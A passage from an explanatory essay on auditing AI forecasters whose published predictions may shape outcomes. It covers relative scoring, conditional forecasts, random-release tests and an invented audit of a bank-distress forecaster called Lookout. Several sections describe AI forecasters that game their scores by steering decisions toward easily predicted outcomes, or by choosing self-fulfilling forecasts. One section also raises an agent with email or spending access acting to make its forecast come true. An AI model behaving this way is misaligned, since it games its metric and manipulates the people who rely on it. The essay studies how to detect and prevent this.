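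The random draw has one advantage over training on old questions. The post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* points out that if the model can't tell which cases will count for training, those cases don't differ systematically from the rest. Good behaviour on sealed forecasts should then carry over to published ones. The audience test can check this, because a model trained this way should give the same number whether the evaluator describes the forecast as sealed or published.

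### Make forecasters compete

Hudson proposes scoring each forecaster on its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A forecaster that makes an event easier to predict makes it easier for everyone, so its own score doesn't improve.

Suppose a company publishes the average of two forecasts for a start-up. Forecaster A gives 80% and forecaster B gives 60%, so investors see 70% and the chance of success rises to 64%. A's expected Brier score is 0.256 and B's is 0.232. A has moved the chance of success towards its own forecast but still loses to B by 0.024. B's score is also better than the 0.240 it would have got if A had been honest. When B gives 60%, A's best reply is also 60%.

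In the setting Hudson analyzes, a decision-maker asks several forecasters what each option would lead to, then picks an option. Hudson proves that if all the forecasters know the true probabilities, relative scoring leads them to be honest about the best option, and that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this. In a simulation with eight options and eight outcomes, models trained on ordinary scores got better at predicting the outcome of the chosen option but eventually got worse at predicting outcomes across all the options, because they were steering the decision-maker towards options that were easy to predict. Models trained on relative scores improved on both measures. Relative scoring also reduced steering in models that had already learned to steer, and one version did so faster than training in which forecasts had no influence on the decision.

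Hudson acknowledges that assuming everyone has the same information is a serious limitation. If A has studied one option closely and B hasn't, A gains whenever the decision-maker picks that option, so A has a reason to promote it. Relative scoring also doesn't help choose between several fixed points, since forecasters that agree on any one of them all score zero.

Some current training methods may already have a similar effect. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning* uses GRPO, in which a model answers the same question several times and the answers that beat the group's average are rewarded. If one real outcome decides all the scores, an answer that influences the outcome also helps the answers it is compared with. This should weaken the reward for steering outcomes, though nobody seems to have tested it on forecasts that people act on.

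### Forecast what follows from each action

The remaining remedy is conditional forecasts, which give the probability of an outcome for each action people might take. The forecaster can still tell the lie described earlier, giving a 20% chance of success to an option that really has a 50% chance. The decision-maker then picks the option with a 25% chance, whose outcome is easier for the forecaster to predict.

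Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules can't prevent this in general, and they examine several repairs. In one, taken from earlier work, the decision-maker chooses partly at random and divides each score by the probability of choosing that option. Suppose the decision-maker takes the option with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. With the ordinary Brier score, lying still improves the forecaster's expected score, lowering it from 0.244 to 0.203. The division makes each option count equally, however often the decision-maker takes it, and lying then worsens the expected score from 0.438 to 0.528.

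But the decision-maker sometimes has to choose the worse option at random. If they choose it only 1% of the time, the forecaster's score on it is multiplied by 100, so a few unlucky outcomes can outweigh all its other scores. Random choice is also unacceptable when the worse option is dangerous, as some medical treatments are.

Another fix is to reward the forecaster when the decision turns out well. In the example, honesty leads to success half the time and the lie only a quarter of the time, so the forecaster does better by being honest. Boeken and colleagues show that adding a bonus for accuracy also makes the forecast for the chosen option correct, as long as the bonus is too small to outweigh the difference between the options. This method needs a single decision-maker with clear aims, so it doesn't suit a crowd of depositors. It also gives the forecaster a stake in the result. That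 is harmless if the forecaster can only answer questions, but an AI agent that can send emails or spend money might find other ways to make the start-up succeed.

### Self-fulfilling answers that nobody trained

Some people who work on AI safety object that careful scoring won't be enough. A sufficiently capable model could infer from general knowledge that certain forecasts make themselves true, even if none of its training forecasts influenced events. It might then give one of those forecasts because it predicts that the forecast will be correct.

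Training on sealed outcomes never rewards a model for picking forecasts for their effects, which is the usual argument that this behaviour won't develop. The argument is good against a learned habit of steering events, but weaker if the model has learned the general aim of being right, because a self-fulfilling forecast is right once people read it. In the newspaper's bank example, a model with that aim would have three correct answers to choose from, and its training would not have determined which one it picks.

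How much this matters depends on whether the model predicts what will happen once people have seen the forecast or what would have happened without it. The evaluator can't tell which from past scores, but can from the audience test, at least for questions like those in the test. The evaluator should repeat the test whenever the company retrains the model or starts selling its forecasts to a larger audience, since either could change which one the model predicts.

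## Combine the tests into a verdict

The tests check separately whether a forecaster has skill when its forecasts stay sealed, whether releasing the forecasts changes outcomes, and whether the forecaster chooses them for their effects. A forecaster has skill if its sealed forecasts score better than a simple rule, such as giving every case the average rate. The table gives the verdict for each combination of results.

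| Skill when sealed | Influence | Selection for effect | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | Skilled. Its public record is good evidence of foresight. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Skilled and influential. Its public record mixes foresight with its own effects. |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Skilled and steering. Its sealed forecasts are useful, but its published ones need correcting. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Skilled, with a habit of steering that has had no effect so far. Retest it if its audience grows. |
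| No | Yes | No | Influential without skill. Any good public record probably comes from its effects. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Steering without skill. Nobody should rely on its forecasts. |
| No | No | Yes | Unskilled, with a habit of steering that has had no effect so far. |
| No | No | No | Neither skilled nor influential. Any good public record was probably luck. |

A forecaster can be both skilled and influential, a possibility left out when we ask whether it foresees events or shapes them. This combination is probably common, because people tend to act on forecasts from systems with good records.

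A "no" in the table requires evidence that any influence is too small to matter, and a statistically non-significant result alone doesn't provide it. Suppose the evaluator decides in advance that only an influence of at least two percentage points matters. An estimate of zero, give or take one point, then justifies a "no". If the estimate is zero, give or take ten points, the evaluator should write "unknown".

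### When a good warning gets a bad score

Influence can also worsen a good score. Suppose an AI gives each of a hundred cities an 80% chance of a blackout during a heatwave, which is correct if nobody acts. If the forecasts stay secret, about 80 cities lose power and the expected Brier score is 0.160. If the grid operators see the forecasts, they buy extra capacity and only 30 cities lose power. The score is then 0.3 × 0.04 + 0.7 × 0.64 = 0.460, far worse than the 0.250 from always forecasting 50%. The steering term is +0.300.

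A rival that waited for the operators to react and then published 30% would score 0.210. It would rank well above the first forecaster on a public leaderboard despite preventing no blackouts. A customer who dropped the first forecaster because of its score could have 50 more blackouts.

Conditional forecasts, which Boeken and colleagues study, would avoid this. The forecaster could give an 80% chance of a blackout if the operators do nothing and 30% if they buy capacity. Nobody should withhold a blackout warning just to check the 80%, so the evidence may have to come from cities where the operators had no spare capacity to buy. Those cities may have had weaker grids to begin with, so their blackout rates could overstate the risk elsewhere.

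### Which tests to trust most

The tests of influence rely on very different assumptions. This list runs from the weakest assumptions to the strongest.

1. **Releasing forecasts at random.** The evaluator has to assume that there are no leaks and no spillovers between cases.
2. **Changing the published number at random.** The assumptions are similar, but there is no sealed group for comparison.
3. **Using accidents and thresholds in past records.** The evaluator has to argue that an outage, a rounding step or a change of version had nothing to do with the outcomes.
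4. **Measuring market reactions.** Getting from traders' beliefs to outcomes, or separating news from pressure, takes further assumptions.
5. **Adjusting old records for public news.** This works only if the evaluator has included all the news that mattered.
6. **Reading the public score.** It measures foresight only if the forecasts had no influence, which is the very thing in question.

The stated-audience test isn't on the list because it shows how the forecaster chooses its forecasts, not what they do to outcomes.

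van Amsterdam and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their paper on medical prediction models, also put a randomised experiment first. They recommend giving some doctors access to a model at random and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. Comparing outcomes before and after a hospital adopts a model is weaker, because other policies may have changed at the same time.

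Even a test that releases forecasts at random misses one kind of influence. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* (King and Mertens, 2023) describes a teacher who gives a pupil harder exercises because of a prediction that the pupil will succeed. The exercises lead to the pupil's success, but without them the pupil would have found some other motivation and succeeded anyway, so comparing outcomes with and without the prediction would show no effect. This hardly matters for judging accuracy, but it may matter for deciding who was responsible.

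If only the last two methods are available, the verdict should usually be "accurate when released, influence unknown". The evaluator can sometimes narrow this down by knowing which way publication could push the outcome. If 31% of banks with a published forecast of 30% get into trouble, and publishing can frighten depositors but never reassure them, the rate without publication was at most 31% and could have been much lower.

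When influence is already implausible, as with a contest forecast of Tesla's deliveries, weak evidence is enough to conclude that the forecaster anticipated the event. Otherwise, combining weak tests helps only if they have different weaknesses, because five analyses that leave out the same piece of news can all reach the same wrong conclusion.

### A worked audit

In this invented example, a company sells forecasts from an AI called Lookout to 300 corporate treasurers, who keep large uninsured deposits at small banks. For each of 3,000 banks, Lookout gives the chance of "distress", meaning the loss of more than a tenth of the bank's deposits within six months. Last year, 31% of the banks with a published forecast of 30% got into distress. The company advertises this as proof of foresight.

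The evaluator first works out which tests are possible. A lottery is too dangerous for the 200 banks with forecasts above 40%, since publishing might start a run and withholding might leave depositors unwarned. That leaves 2,800 banks. To keep the arithmetic simple, half of them have a published forecast of 10% and the other half, the "flagged" banks, have 30%. The evaluator releases half the forecasts in each group and seals the rest. Lookout also forecasts the risk if nobody sees its number, which is 10% for the first group and 25% for the flagged banks.

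| Test | Where it is possible | Result (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed forecasts | 1,400 banks | Distress at 24% of flagged banks and 10% of the others |
| Random release | 2,800 banks | Release adds 7 points at flagged banks (2 to 12) and 0 at the others (−3 to 3) |
| Share prices | 120 flagged banks with listed shares | No detectable reaction to release |
| Panel of banking analysts | Flagged banks | The forecast raises their estimates of distress but not of bad loans |
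| Threshold in old records | Banks with forecasts near 50% | 11 points more distress just above 50% (−3 to 25) |
| Stated audience | All banks | The forecast for flagged banks rises from 25% to 30% when treasurers will see it |

Lookout has some skill. Its sealed forecasts score 0.136, which is better than the 0.141 it would get by giving every bank the average sealed rate of 17%. The advantage is small because distress is hard to predict, but flagged banks got into distress more than twice as often as the others.

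**Influence.** Releasing Lookout's forecasts raised the distress rate at flagged banks from 24% to 31%. That is about 49 extra cases among the 700 flagged banks whose forecasts the company released, though the number could be from 16 to 82. The advertised match between 30% and 31% was therefore partly a result of releasing the forecasts.

The share prices seem to contradict this. Judging by how these shares respond to other bad news, a seven-point rise in the chance of distress should have lowered their prices by about 1%, but they barely moved. The evaluator should first check whether the two tests covered the same people, rather than average the results. Lookout's access logs show that only treasurers opened the forecasts, so shareholders had no reason to react.

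The evaluator then looks for direct evidence of the suspected route. In the month after release, large deposits fell by 9% at flagged banks with released forecasts and by 5% at those with sealed ones. This supports the lottery's result and explains why share prices did not reflect the effect. If deposits had fallen equally, chance would have been a more likely explanation for that result, and the evaluator should have repeated the lottery. The treasurers might also have moved their money to banks with sealed forecasts, which would exaggerate the gap, but their records show that most of it went to large banks outside the study.

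The analysts' answers suggest that the forecasts create pressure more than they provide new information about the banks' health. This evidence is weaker because the analysts aren't the people who withdraw the money.

**Selection for effect.** Lookout gives flagged banks a 25% probability when the evaluator describes the forecast as sealed and 30% when treasurers will see it. The actual rates are 24% and 31%, so Lookout seems to be anticipating its influence honestly.

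A forecaster optimizing its Brier score would probably have lowered its forecast instead. If each percentage point in the forecast adds 0.4 percentage points to the chance of distress, as in the funding example, publishing 0% would calm depositors and reduce the chance of distress to 19%. The expected Brier score would be 0.190, compared with 0.214 for publishing 30%.

The company's owner also runs a fund that can bet against bank shares. If Lookout's forecasts were skewed to help the fund, its 10% forecasts should also have risen when they were going to be public, but they didn't. The fund's records contain no bets against the banks in the study.

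For forecasts of up to 40%, the verdict is that Lookout is skilled and influential, with no sign of selection for effect. For higher forecasts, the best evidence comes from one client, an investment fund whose software withdraws its deposits when a forecast reaches 50%. The records show more distress just above that threshold, but with only 90 cases on each side, the difference could be chance. Lookout's influence on banks with forecasts above 40% remains unknown, though an alarming forecast seems more likely to frighten depositors than a mild one.

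### Is influence a fault?

One argument against influence is that it hides mistakes. King and Mertens imagine three police captains who receive predictions of where crime will be high. Unknown to them, a software bug has made the predictions almost random. The first captain sends more officers to the predicted areas, and they record more crime there, so the predictions seem to come true. The second only changes which officers patrol those areas, and finds that the predictions are no better than chance. The third sends officers away from those areas, so they record less crime where the software predicted more. Only the second and third captains have a reason to investigate.

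King and Mertens call this "errors without error signals". It can get worse over time if the first captain comes to trust the software more, or if its developers train the next version on the distorted crime figures. Trust doesn't always grow, though. In Naito and Shirado's five-round experiment, the AI's fixed predictions became more accurate, but participants' estimates of its accuracy stayed at about 58%.

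A forecaster's influence can also harm people while raising its measured accuracy, as in the radiotherapy example from van Amsterdam and colleagues. The hospital in that example used to treat everyone, so its model could only have got better at separating survivors from non-survivors because more of the patients who lost the treatment died.

The same improvement in accuracy can also occur when patients benefit. If a hospital that used to treat nobody starts giving a helpful but scarce treatment to patients with a good outlook, their survival improves, which widens the gap between them and the other patients. This reasoning assumes only two groups of patients, both treated the same way beforehand. In the paper's simulations, harmful models could look substantially more accurate after adoption even without extreme treatment effects. The paper also notes that American and European regulators'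 guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance, which wouldn't reveal this harm.

Similar worries arise outside medicine. *Making a Murderer* (Khosrowi and van Basshuysen, 2024) argues that tools courts use to predict reoffending may cause some of it. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls for research on AI forecasts that could help cause a recession by worrying investors. *We Need to Talk About Self-Fulfilling Predictions* (Khosrowi, Ahlers and van Basshuysen, 2025) urges researchers to investigate and manage such systems, and argues that developers, the organisations that use them, regulators and policymakers all have new responsibilities.

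But some forecasts are useful because they influence people. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year. He later revised this to every two years. The prediction became a target for the industry's engineers, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "Moore's law" as its example of a forecast that helped companies, investors and governments coordinate long-term plans. It quotes Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

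People still disagree about how much of Moore's success was foresight. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* contrasts two views. The writer Kevin Kelly thinks the trend was inherent in the materials, so people could do little to speed it up. Brock disagrees and compares the trend to a law passed by Congress. He thinks chipmakers agreed to keep to it because making a chip takes many interdependent steps, and the companies supplying the tools and materials had to advance together. Nobody could settle the question with a randomized test because there was only one chip industry.

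Moore also had a commercial interest in his forecast. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Intel and its predecessor Fairchild, argues that he designed it partly to sell chips and beat competitors. Moore and his associates promoted it heavily and set up the industry's official roadmaps. This coordinated the whole industry, but it also strengthened Intel's position until the mid-2010s.

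Some philosophers object to deliberate influence, even for good ends. In *Performative Power in Science*, van Basshuysen reports Eric Winsberg and Stephanie Harvard's argument that changing outcomes is never a legitimate purpose for a scientific model. Choosing a model for its effects means deciding which outcome is desirable, and they think scientists have no democratic mandate to decide that for the public. *Performative Paternalism* (2025) replies that deliberate steering could be justified under some conditions.

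van Basshuysen thinks the real problem is influence out of proportion to knowledge. A prediction of a bank failure matters much more when it comes from a famous institute than from a stranger, even if the institute knows no more. van Basshuysen's framework doesn't include a practical test of how much a forecaster knows, but sealed scores can provide one for AI forecasters. By this standard, Lookout has a problem, because a small amount of skill comes with enough influence to push dozens of banks into distress. The treasurers are entitled to protect their companies' money, but the banks' other depositors bear some of the cost.

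### What the report should contain

The evaluator's report should let readers judge both skill and influence. For Lookout, the main entries would be as follows.

| Entry | Lookout |
|---|---|
| Sealed skill | 0.136, against 0.141 for giving every bank the average rate |
| Published forecasts, scored with and without release | 0.152 released, 0.138 sealed |
| Steering term, with 95% confidence interval | +0.014 (−0.002 to +0.030) overall; +0.028 (+0.009 to +0.047) at flagged banks |
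| Effect on distress | +7 points at flagged banks (2 to 12); 0 at the others (−3 to 3) |
| Audience | 300 treasurers with large uninsured deposits |
| Trading and other actions | The owner's fund can bet against bank shares but made no such bets in the study; one client withdraws deposits automatically at 50% |
| Not tested by lottery | 200 banks with forecasts above 40% |
| Verdict | Skilled and influential for forecasts up to 40%; influence unknown above that |

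The second row gives scores for the same published numbers in both conditions, so its sealed score differs slightly from the first row's. Lookout's influence brought the distress rate at flagged banks closer to the published 30%, but it made the Brier score worse because the rate also moved closer to 50%. The overall steering term is too small to reveal this influence, so the report should also include the effect on distress.

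The audience entry should cover more than the number of subscribers. Van Basshuysen suggests that a forecast's influence depends on how many people it reaches, whether they believe it, and whether it matters to them. Lookout reaches only 300 people, but they control enough money to hurt a small bank. A million readers with small insured deposits might have less effect.

The report should cover trading and ownership even when the evaluator finds no wrongdoing. Fybish and Susnjak point out that a company with influential enough predictions can steer people towards outcomes that profit it. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations they make predictions about. If that isn't possible, readers should at least know who stands to gain from the forecasts.

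Advertising a favourable report can also make it out of date. If the company advertises that an independent audit found Lookout skilled, more treasurers may subscribe and withdraw their money faster. The evaluator should therefore date the verdict and repeat the lottery once the audience has grown.
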